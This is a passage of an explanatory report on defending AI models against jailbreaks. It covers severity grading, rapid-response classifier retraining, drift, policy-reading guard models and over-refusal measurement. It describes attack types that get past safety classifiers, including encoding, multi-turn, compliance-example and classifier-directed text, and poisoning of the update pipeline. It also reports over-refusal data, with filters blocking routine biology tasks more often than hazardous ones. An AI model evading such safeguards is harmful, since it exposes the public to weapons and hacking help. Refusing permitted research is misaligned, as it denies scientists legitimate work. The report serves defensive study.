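The forecast range of one day in ten to one day in five is about 36 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak stays open for three days, counting both the time before Anthropic notices it and the time to fix it, the forecast allows about 12 to 24 new ones a year, provided they don't overlap. If each stays open for ten days, it allows only four to seven. So the forecast can fail because people find jailbreaks too often or because Anthropic is slow to notice them, and there is no measurement of how quickly Anthropic notices them. The forecast also leaves out private jailbreaks,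 which could stay open far longer.

Software developers don't always notice attacks quickly either. In December 2021, the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. According to TechTarget's *Everything You Need to Know About the Log4j Vulnerability*, the head of the internet security company Cloudflare said the company had seen attacks as early as December 1, over a week before the flaw was widely known.

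A model developer could find a similar date by retraining a classifier on a new jailbreak, running it over stored conversations and noting the earliest one it flags. That date would give a minimum for how long the jailbreak had been in use, though the search could go back only as far as the developer's stored conversations. Publishing even a few of these dates would let others check the forecast.

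### Why jailbreaks need grades

A developer with several reporting channels can expect more reports than it can treat as urgent, many of them unimportant. Anthropic expects many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5, some narrow ones that unblock a specific harmful behavior, and perhaps a universal one. In a public demo of Anthropic's earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first question, but only four did so on all eight.

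Many jailbreaks are minor because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a zone it calls the safety margin. Someone might get past a classifier and receive help with, say, a routine security check that the company would have been content to allow. This is still a jailbreak because a safeguard failed, but an attacker gains almost nothing from it.

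Fixing every jailbreak at once would risk more over-refusal. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed four factors that determine how and how quickly it responds to a jailbreak: whether the jailbreak is public, how universal it is and how well it preserves the model's abilities, what resources the fix needs, and how the fix would affect legitimate users.

In 2026 Anthropic noted that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so developers had no common standard for what to fix first and governments had none for when to step in. The Fable 5 withdrawal had just shown how damaging a disagreement about severity could be.

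### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic worked on such a standard with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and published an early draft in July 2026. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

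An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from it, while ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon it could cause harm outside a test.

| Axis | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets little beyond what existing tools already offer | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
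| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

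Capability gain concerns hacking skill, so a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower than one that speeds up professionals. The score also drops if only some of the model's many outputs work, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the good ones. Ease of weaponization instead depends on skill with language models, and it measures how much work an attacker who already has the jailbreak recipe must do to turn it into an attack.

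The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level, but a jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. For example, a publicly posted one-line prompt that always works would score high for ease and discoverability, but it would still be CJS-0 if it only made the model find flaws that any free scanner finds. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's own examples. A database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is CJS-0, and a public prompt that switches off the model's safety behavior for many offensive tasks is CJS-4.

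Discoverability is probably the hardest axis to score, since it depends on what other people know. If a researcher spends months on a technique and reports it in confidence, the score is zero. But someone else may have already found it, and the developer could learn this only through the channels described above.

The assessor can raise the final grade above the provisional level but can't lower it, which stops a developer from playing down an embarrassing result after scoring. The developer can still influence the grade somewhat beforehand, when it chooses which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with.

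Anthropic gives several reasons for raising a jailbreak's grade. One is that a particular output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Another is that the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings.

A jailbreak can also get a higher grade if no near-term mitigation exists, for example when it exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to patch. Attackers have more time to use a jailbreak that takes longer to patch. The encoding jailbreak that forced Anthropic to restructure its weapons classifiers would be a good candidate for a higher grade if the scale covered weapons. But this criterion also makes the grade depend partly on the developer's own engineering. The same technique could deserve a higher grade on one company's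 model than on another's because the first company can't fix it as quickly, and each company judges for itself how quickly it can fix a jailbreak.

For the worst jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. It also said it was creating a team to watch its key submission channels around the clock.

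### Log4Shell before and after disclosure

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, the vulnerability that Cloudflare saw attackers use early. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is large, so the grade is severe. In another case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing as in the earlier cases.

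So the floor applies only to a single assessment. A jailbreak's grade can fall from one year to the next, and it could also rise if a technique that was secret at the first assessment became public.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10 by how badly an attacker could damage a system that has the flaw. Oracle lists Log4Shell with a base score of 10.0, and that score doesn't drop once scanners can detect the flaw. The CJS grade instead describes what the model adds to an attacker's existing means, so the same vulnerability could have a CVSS score of 10 and a CJS grade of 0.

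A baseline that moves as tools improve suits hacking fairly well, because defenders benefit from better tools too. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the related point that capabilities considered advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice. By the time everyone can scan for a flaw, most careful organizations will have repaired it.

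The baseline for grading a jailbreak also includes other companies' models. If a competitor releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak that unblocks the same abilities in the developer's own model gets a lower grade, although attackers now have two ways to get the help. The grade is then a fair guide to how much the developer would achieve by patching its model, but it understates the danger. Anthropic had made the opposite choice for weapons a year earlier. It measured harm against the tools that attackers would have had in 2023, so a jailbreak of the weapons classifiers doesn't become less serious when other language models catch up.

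### Criticism and a successor

Security specialists have long argued over whether CVSS is a good guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a reply to Anthropic's July 2026 proposal, calls the four axes a solid foundation but warns against repeating the history of CVSS. It cites research showing that choosing what to patch by CVSS severity alone was about as good as choosing at random. Security teams responded by adding other measures. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use a vulnerability within 30 days, and the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization framework has organizations decide based on their own circumstances. The US government's cybersecurity agency has now replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with that framework.

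By this standard, the CJS scale lacks measures of whether attackers are using the jailbreak and what the jailbroken model can access. Anthropic's example of the worst class does involve active use, but none of the scale's axes records it. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in a model that controls a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The developer often can't know what a deployed model can access, so at least part of the grading would fall to the organizations that use it. Most organizations never did the equivalent work for CVSS.

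Another objection is about who owns the scale. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, but describes the proposal as a bid to set rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber would rather have an independent body maintain the scale, and suggests OWASP, a security organization with its own draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer discloses being a founding member of that project. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes 0DIN's own score, from 0 to 10, for ranking jailbreak techniques.

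Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The framework has the same moving baseline as the draft and the same four axes under slightly different names, each scored from 0 to 3. As in the draft, the capability gain score caps the final rating.

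In the Forum's framework, a jailbreak gets the top score for breadth when one technique works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets the top score for capability gain when the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. Many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and a developer can measure this by running the same tasks on the jailbroken model and on an unguarded copy. A score of zero means that ordinary security practice and platform rules should deal with the jailbreak, not that it is harmless.

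The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework aims to provide a common method for measuring attempts to get around cybersecurity safeguards. Like Anthropic's draft, it does not include a shared scale for jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons.

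## Turning a few observed jailbreaks into an updated classifier

A jailbreak report usually contains one or a few working prompts. A classifier trained only on those would learn to recognize little else, so an attacker could get past it by changing the wording or asking about a different weapon. The developer has to use these few examples to train a classifier that blocks the whole technique.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) introduced the term "rapid response" and proposed a way to update a classifier using a few observed jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues were pessimistic about defenses that stay fixed after release. Attackers had publicly broken even the best methods for hardening language models within hours, and a decade of work on similar attacks in image recognition had brought little progress. They suggested that developers assume, as software makers long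 have, that some attacks will succeed, then watch for jailbreaks and block each new type soon after it appears.

### From one prompt to a thousand

The procedure starts with one successful jailbreak prompt. A language model receives this prompt and a different harmful request, summarizes the prompt's strategy, and writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to that request. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation. They made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack, spread over many harmful requests, using Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

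Proliferation resembles automated red teaming in that a model writes the attacks, but it looks for variants of a known attack instead of new ones. It also resembles the augmentation step in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, except that the model infers the disguise from the example attack, which saves time but allows more mistakes.

Some of the variants are wrong. In one example from Peng and colleagues, the target request was about making a bomb, but the model wrote a prompt about a device that warns the neighbors in an emergency. If the developer labels this prompt as an attack, the classifier learns that emergency planning is suspicious. The training sets contained about 1,000 variants per type of attack, so the researchers apparently kept nearly everything the model wrote, including the failures.

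The developer then retrains the classifier on the variants and an equal number of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues made one pass through 5,000 to 6,000 of each. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the classifier's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, so it needs much less computing power than retraining all the weights.

The last step is to recalibrate the threshold, because retraining shifts all of the classifier's scores. Peng and colleagues set the new threshold so that the whole system refused the same share of harmless requests as before, measured on the training data. Without this step, it would be hard to tell a better classifier from a stricter one. A classifier that blocks 1% of harmless requests before an update and 3% after it would probably catch more attacks even if it had learned nothing. If it still blocks 1% and catches more attacks,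 it has become better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests.

### Five ways to use the examples

Peng and colleagues compared five methods, including retraining the classifier, which they call guard fine-tuning. All five use only the user's prompt, so they can run before the model answers.

The simplest method uses regular expressions, patterns that software can search for in a text. A language model writes a pattern for each known attack and variant. If the pattern fails to match the attack or also matches a harmless request, the model gets this feedback and tries again, up to five times. The system then blocks any prompt that matches one of the patterns. Antivirus programs that search files for known signatures work similarly.

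Another method converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trains a simple classifier on these lists. This takes very little computing power. To reduce false alarms, the researchers gave each harmless request five times the weight of an attack.

The few-shot guard requires no training. For each new prompt, the system looks up the five most similar known attacks or variants and gives them to the existing classifier as examples. Updating the guard only requires adding new attacks or variants to the collection.

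The last method attaches a short reminder of the main model's principles to the end of the user's prompt instead of using a classifier. A language model writes the reminder and revises it until the known attack fails and a harmless request still gets an answer. This method has the same weakness as changing the system prompt.

### RapidResponseBench

To compare the methods, Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench, a test made up of six published types of attack. In one, a second model keeps refining a prompt until it works. The other five are hiding the request in a writing or coding task, persuading the model to add a warning instead of refusing, filling the prompt with examples of compliance, approaching the forbidden topic over several messages, and encoding the request.

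Each defense was given a few successful examples of each type of jailbreak, then tested on new attacks of the same types and on unseen variants, such as a different code or a different kind of writing task. The variants simulated attackers who modify a jailbreak after a developer blocks it. Each set of attacks was based on 100 harmful requests, with no overlap between the training set and the two test sets. The main models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, all with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as the input classifier.

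The fine-tuned guard did best. With one example of each jailbreak type, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on those types and by 93.6% on unseen variants of them, averaged over the three models.

Regular expressions adapted nearly as quickly from one example, with a more than 15-fold reduction on seen types. But they did considerably worse on the variants, as did the embedding classifier. This is not surprising for regular expressions, because they match an attack's wording, which an attacker can easily change. Oddly, the reminder method sometimes did better on variants than on seen attacks.

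All the methods caused at least slightly more refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user questions to ChatGPT. The fine-tuned guard caused the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues point out that the test partly favors this guard, because the harmless training examples also came from WildChat, which was probably not in Llama Guard 2's original training data. Some of the benefit may come from adapting to WildChat's questions, and that part would be smaller on a service whose users ask different ones.

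### How much the variants help

Peng and colleagues also ran the test with fewer variants, still using one observed jailbreak per type. In the run with no variants, they repeated the observed prompt to keep the training set the same size, so any difference between the runs came from the variety of the examples, not their number.

The fine-tuned guard's average attack success rate over both tests was 12% without proliferation and about 1.3% with 1,000 proliferation attempts per type. The rates for regular expressions and the embedding classifier roughly halved. The reminder method did better than fine-tuning without variants, but it hardly improved as the researchers added them and ended up worse than fine-tuning.

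Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less than generating more of them. The attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with the strongest model (405 billion parameters) than with the weakest (8 billion), but some stronger models gave worse results than weaker ones. A developer with a limited budget would probably do better to generate more variants than to pay for a better model. This also helps with speed, because text generation is easy to run in parallel.

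### What the benchmark leaves out

None of the attackers in RapidResponseBench adapted to the updated classifier. The researchers chose the variants in advance, and the variants stay close to the original jailbreaks. The 93.6% therefore measures how well the classifier handles those variants, and an attacker who can keep submitting prompts until one gets through might do much better. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how rapid response works may be able to design strategies against it, and leave this for further research.

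While building the benchmark, the researchers found that Llama Guard easily stopped the attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. To have a working attack to test, they added text aimed at the classifier itself. This worked because the classifier is also a language model and tends to follow instructions in its input. Developers who use one language model to guard another therefore have to defend both.

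The benchmark also assumes that a reliable judge identifies successful jailbreaks after the fact. In practice, the developer depends on the reporting channels described earlier, which have gaps. Peng and colleagues add that rapid response can prevent real-world misuse only if the developer deploys the update quickly and each failure is low-stakes, so that a few harmful answers before the update don't do serious damage.

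### Adoption at Anthropic

Anthropic made rapid response part of its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. After someone finds a jailbreak, Anthropic generates similar examples and trains a new classifier on them.

Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming. It sorted them by date, generated variants of the attacks in the first half, trained on the variants, and tested the new classifier on the second half. The attack success rate fell about 20-fold, from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench in that people trying to win a reward wrote the prompts, and the test prompts came later than the training prompts, as they would after a real update.

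But the people who wrote the second half were attacking the old classifiers and had no chance to probe the new one for attacks it still missed. If many of them also kept using techniques from the first half, the test would be easier than a real month after an update. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of *Constitutional Classifiers*, also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, so the result is not independent. The update also raised false positives on some advanced biology questions.

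Anthropic expects its classifiers to get stronger with repeated updates because, in its earlier research, training against one category of jailbreak also helped against categories left out of training.

The procedure also lets outsiders influence the classifier's training data, since some of the examples come from people who submit jailbreaks. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that submitted examples can corrupt the update pipeline, so developers need to vet submissions before training on them.

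### Retraining every week as jailbreaks change

Rapid response can't start until somebody notices a jailbreak. A developer could instead retrain the classifier on a schedule, using whatever traffic has come in. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023.

The harmless requests came from real conversations in WildChat. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Companies don't share records of which jailbreaks people use each day, so Piet and colleagues estimated this from archived vote counts. They assumed that half of the attackers were novices who pick popular jailbreaks, and half were experienced users who pick whatever is gaining votes fastest. In each group, the chance of choosing jailbreak i was

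p = φᵢ / (φ₁ + … + φₘ)

where m is the number of jailbreaks on the site and φᵢ is either the jailbreak's net votes (for novices) or the rate at which it is gaining them (for experienced users), with negative values counted as zero. Suppose the site lists two jailbreaks. One has 300 votes and gains one a day, and the other has 100 votes and gains nine a day. Novices choose the older one 75% of the time, while experienced users choose the newer one 90% of the time. Averaged over both groups, the newer jailbreak already accounts for 57.5% of attacks, although it has only a quarter of the votes.

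The researchers trained a small classifier, based on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, an effect known as drift. The classifier became outdated because people had moved on to other jailbreaks, not because anyone was attacking it in particular.

Retraining prevented most of the decline. Each week, the current classifier labeled the new requests as harmful or harmless, and the researchers added them to the training data for the next version. No human labeled anything after the first month. With the threshold set to block one harmless request in 1,000, the retrained classifier caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, against 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining with correct labels for every request, which would be far too expensive in practice, also gave 99.7%.

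The classifier could improve by training on its own labels because universal jailbreaks changed slowly. A new jailbreak usually resembled an earlier one closely enough for the classifier to recognize it, though with less confidence. Training on it made the classifier more confident, which prepared it for the next small change.

The method depends on an accurate initial classifier and frequent updates. When people had labeled only the first week of data, weekly updates caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for a classifier retrained on correct labels. Monthly updates caught 95.6%, hardly better than the 95.5% for a classifier that was never updated. At a false-positive rate of 1%, weekly updates did slightly worse than no updates, because the classifier's early mistakes had become part of its training data. Retraining on only the most uncertain half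 of the data to save money also made the classifier worse than the one that was never updated.

This method works much less well when attacks change suddenly. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of attack that were absent from their data, both generated by automated search for effective text. The self-trained classifier caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. If a classifier that misses this many attacks labels its own training data, it will label most of the new attacks harmless.

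They therefore added a second system, active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a moderation tool flags an answer as harmful, the system separates the harmful question from the text around it. It then combines that text with ten other harmful questions, each about a different type of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers are harmful in at least five categories, the system treats the text as a universal jailbreak. This caught 51% of one kind of computer-generated attack and 79% of the other. On the ordinary data it did worse than the self-trained classifier and flagged harmless requests more often, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts instead of retraining on its results automatically.

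Active monitoring could supply the first example that rapid response needs. When it was tested, the main model gave no harmful answer in 43% of the self-trained classifier's misses, which suggests that the jailbreak or the question was too weak to do damage. Active monitoring detected three quarters of the rest.

The data include only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote by hand in 2023, when a working jailbreak was easy to find and copy. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the classifier or try to evade it. Attackers facing a strong classifier have a reason to change their methods abruptly, so the 99.7% figure would probably not hold against them.

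### Classifiers that read a written policy

Both approaches so far change the classifier's weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that developers can update by editing a written policy instead. Each model takes the policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies, and then gives its verdict along with the reasoning.

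A conventional classifier learns only from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to a policy, so changing the policy means relabeling and retraining. Anthropic's constitution shortens this process, but the developer still has to generate examples and train. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can change a paragraph of the policy, and the model applies the new rule to the next request.

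OpenAI developed the approach for its own products in a tool called Safety Reasoner, the reasoning model in the second tier of GPT-5's biology safeguards. OpenAI first trained it on labeling tasks, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. OpenAI says it can now update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model with a strict policy and relaxes the policy after learning more about the risks.

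Developers can also share a policy separately from the classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, so that other developers can copy them into their own systems. This is perhaps the closest the field has to a distributed patch file, although the policies cover what teenagers should see, not jailbreaks. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), another model of this type, has a fixed list of categories, such as malicious code and dangerous weapons, whose criteria users can adjust with written rules while the model runs.

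OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measures how well such models follow a policy. OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right for all of them. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size, which had no training for this task, scored 32.5%. The scores look low partly because the test is so strict. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would be right on all five only about 47% of the time.

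OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a model that reasons from the policy, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power, which adds about 19% to the computing power used for everything else. The first constitutional classifiers added 23.7%. To limit the time and computing power needed, OpenAI uses a first tier of small classifiers and sometimes checks an answer while the user is already reading it. *LPG* (2026), a study of how to shorten this reasoning, found that guard models that write out their reasoning were more than ten times slower than those that don't.

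Skipping the reasoning makes the model worse at following new rules. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), models that reasoned did 3–4% better than models that didn't on tests with custom policies. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence hurt performance slightly on ordinary safety tests and more on complex custom policies. The paper suggests using reasoning only when the rules have changed, so most of the extra computation would come just after an update.

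Writing the policy is a separate skill. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, published with ROOST, an organization that develops open tools for online safety, explains how to write policies for these models and how long to make them. *ConsisGuard* (2026), which presents another reasoning classifier, warns that incomplete or ambiguous policies may still lead to wrong decisions. A developer can identify and rewrite an ambiguous rule, but can't do the same with a flaw in a model's weights. Still, the model may not apply the new rule as intended. Its written reasoning helps to find out why a decision went wrong, but OpenAI cautions that this reasoning can contain made-up content, including rules that are not in the policy.

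### Comparing the three routes

The studies used different attacks, models and false-positive rates, so their figures can't be ranked against each other, but they do show where each approach is strong.

| Route | What the developer needs | Time for an update | Performance on modified attacks | Performance on entirely new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid response | At least one observed jailbreak | Under three hours to train and test at Anthropic, then sometimes days to deploy | Attack success cut by 93.6% from one example | No specific protection until somebody reports the first example |
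| Continuous retraining | A month of labeled data, then ordinary traffic | Weekly in the tests | Caught 99.7% of slowly changing jailbreaks | Caught 10% and 14% of two new kinds |
| Policy-reading classifier | A clear written rule | The time it takes to write and test the rule | Not measured before and after a policy edit | Not measured before and after a policy edit |

Policy-reading classifiers are the fastest to update, but the evidence that they stop jailbreaks is the weakest. OpenAI's classification tests measure how well the models apply a policy to content, not how many jailbreaks they stop after a policy edit. Editing is most useful when the policy has a gap, for example when a newly discovered technique makes a previously harmless topic dangerous. Most jailbreaks don't exploit such a gap. If an attacker encodes a question about a forbidden weapon, the policy already forbids answering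 it, and the classifier failed to recognize the question. Adding a rule about encoded requests only helps if the classifier can work out what the encoded text means.

If a jailbreak hides its subject from OpenAI's small biology classifier, it never reaches the reasoning model, so no edit to the policy can stop it. The developer has to retrain the small classifier, and rapid response is the obvious way to do that.

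Continuous retraining doesn't replace rapid response either, but it might reduce the number of urgent cases. If weekly updates keep up with gradual changes in public jailbreaks, the people who handle reports can concentrate on new techniques. Rapid response relies on somebody having confirmed that a prompt was a jailbreak, while self-training relies on the classifier's own labels, so self-training takes less work but is riskier to leave unattended.

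A developer could also use the routes in sequence. If the reasoning model can recognize the attack, the developer could edit a policy on the first day and use the verdicts to collect more examples while a faster classifier trains on variants of the original attack. Once the faster classifier passes its tests, the developer could remove the temporary rule. Chamilo's developers worked in a similar order, adding a quick block first and the proper fix later. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published results for such a combination, so it is unclear how much time it would save.

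## Setting the threshold and checking for over-refusal and other regressions

An updated classifier can catch the jailbreak that prompted the update but may also block harmless questions that the old version allowed, or miss a jailbreak that the old version stopped. Before releasing the update, the developer therefore has to reset the threshold and test for both kinds of regression.

### How developers choose a threshold

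A developer usually sets a limit on over-refusal and then picks the threshold that catches the most attacks within it. The 2025 version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers needed two thresholds, one for prompts and one for answers. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks in their test data while staying within three limits on refusals. On WildChat conversations with several messages, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the unguarded model's refusal rate. On single WildChat questions, the whole system could refuse at most 5%. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful, the classifiers could add at most five percentage points.

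For the 2026 design, Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler rule and set their classifiers to block 0.1% of WildChat. Fixing that share let them compare how well different versions resisted attacks, since no version could look better merely by being stricter.

The harmless requests used to set a threshold should be ones the classifier hasn't trained on. Peng and colleagues used the training data instead. A classifier has learned to give those requests low scores, so new harmless requests will probably score a little higher, and more of them will exceed the threshold. This may be one reason refusals on WildChat rose slightly even for their recalibrated guard.

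Measuring over-refusal also takes a lot of requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposed system for screening genetic designs made by AI agents, refused none of 288 legitimate research requests. A system that wrongly refuses 1% of such requests would still refuse none of the 288 about one time in twenty, so the 95% upper bound on BioFirewall's refusal rate is 1.03%. As a rule of thumb, if a classifier refuses none of n harmless requests, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. Showing that a classifier refuses fewer than 0.05% of harmless requests therefore takes about 6,000 of them with no refusals.

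### Published refusal rates

Anthropic has published refusal rates for several versions of its classifiers. In the table, "all four types" means that the version covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Version | Weapons covered | Measured on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | All four types | Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused |
| Improved version, 2025 | All four types | Claude.ai traffic | About 1.74% refused |
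| Version for chemical weapons, 2025 | Chemical only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals than without classifiers |
| Input and output classifiers, rebuilt for comparison | All four types | Live traffic | 0.073% refused |
| Exchange classifier | All four types | Live traffic | 0.038% refused |
| Two-stage cascade | All four types | Live traffic | 0.036% refused |
| Probe with Haiku classifier | All four types | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | 0.050% refused |

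Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public summary of the 2026 work, presents the new system's 0.05% flag rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the classifiers refused. The 0.38% is the increase in the share of conversations refused, compared with the same model without classifiers. If conversations averaged five queries and each flag fell in a different conversation, a flag rate of 0.05% per query would be about 0.25% per conversation. The two systems also covered different weapons and protected different models.

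The earlier figure is also imprecise. An extra 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. Classifiers can only add refusals, so the true increase is presumably above zero. If all 19 extra refusals came from the classifiers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2% to 0.6%.

A fairer comparison is with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the 2025 design, which makes the drop to 0.050% about a third. The final system refused more often than the exchange classifier or the cascade, so its gains over them were in compute and resistance to attack. The four rates aren't fully comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues say in one place that they come from the first week after deployment and in another that the 0.050% comes from a month in which the system ran alongside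 the live one.

Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt 2025 design and the exchange classifier to block 0.1% of WildChat, yet on live traffic one refused almost twice as often as the other. The two protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, whose users may ask different questions. A limit set on public conversations is useful for comparing classifiers in the laboratory, but the developer still has to measure the refusal rate on its own traffic.

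### Why nearly every flag is a false alarm

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and ten of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. With a flag rate of 0.05%, the classifier blocks 5,000 exchanges. Even if it catches all ten attempts, the other 4,990 are harmless, so 99.8% of the flags are false alarms. With a flag rate of 0.005%, it would block 500 exchanges, and 98% of them would still be harmless.

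This lets developers use the flag rate to estimate over-refusal without reading and labeling conversations, as Anthropic does when it describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. But the flag rate is almost useless for measuring how well the classifier catches attacks. If the classifier missed all ten attempts, it would block 4,990 exchanges instead of 5,000, a difference too small to notice on a chart. An update can therefore remove most of the classifier's protection while the flag rate stays steady, so developers need separate tests with known jailbreaks.

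The average also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Suppose that 1% of the traffic, or 100,000 exchanges a day, is about biology, and that these exchanges receive 4,000 of the day's 5,000 false flags. The classifier then refuses 4% of the biology exchanges and about 0.01% of the other 9.9 million, so a question about biology is about 400 times as likely to be refused as any other. If refusals were independent, a biologist who sends 20 questions a day would have a 56% chance of at least one refusal every day, even though the service's overall rate is one in 2,000.

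### Which users get refused

The few published measurements by field show this kind of concentration. Of 1,000 chemistry conversations that Sharma and colleagues selected from WildChat, the model alone refused 3.6%, and the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and 26% of the much harder ones in GPQA. At equal resistance to attacks, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that small classifiers lack the knowledge to distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

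Biologists have since built their own tests. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. In one hazardous task, the request looked like ordinary protein production, and only an attached data file showed that the protein was a toxin. The researchers ran each of 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task.

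The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, before the model worked on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, refused 4% of the routine tasks itself, while the filter blocked 40%.

Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues think the filters were reacting to alarming vocabulary in both sets. If so, moving the threshold won't help, and the developer has to retrain the classifier or let a model examine the data files. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok to judge whether a task was acceptable, the agents correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when they simply received the task.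 The filters blocked so many runs that this comparison is based on a small sample.

Some of these refusals may be what the developers wanted. Wintermute and colleagues say their routine tasks are not perfectly safe and developers can reasonably draw the line in different places. LatchBio, a company that helped make the benchmark, wrote in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that it couldn't separate the classifiers' performance from that of other parts of the providers' systems. The results are still a good measure of what a working biologist would experience, but a weaker measure of any single classifier.

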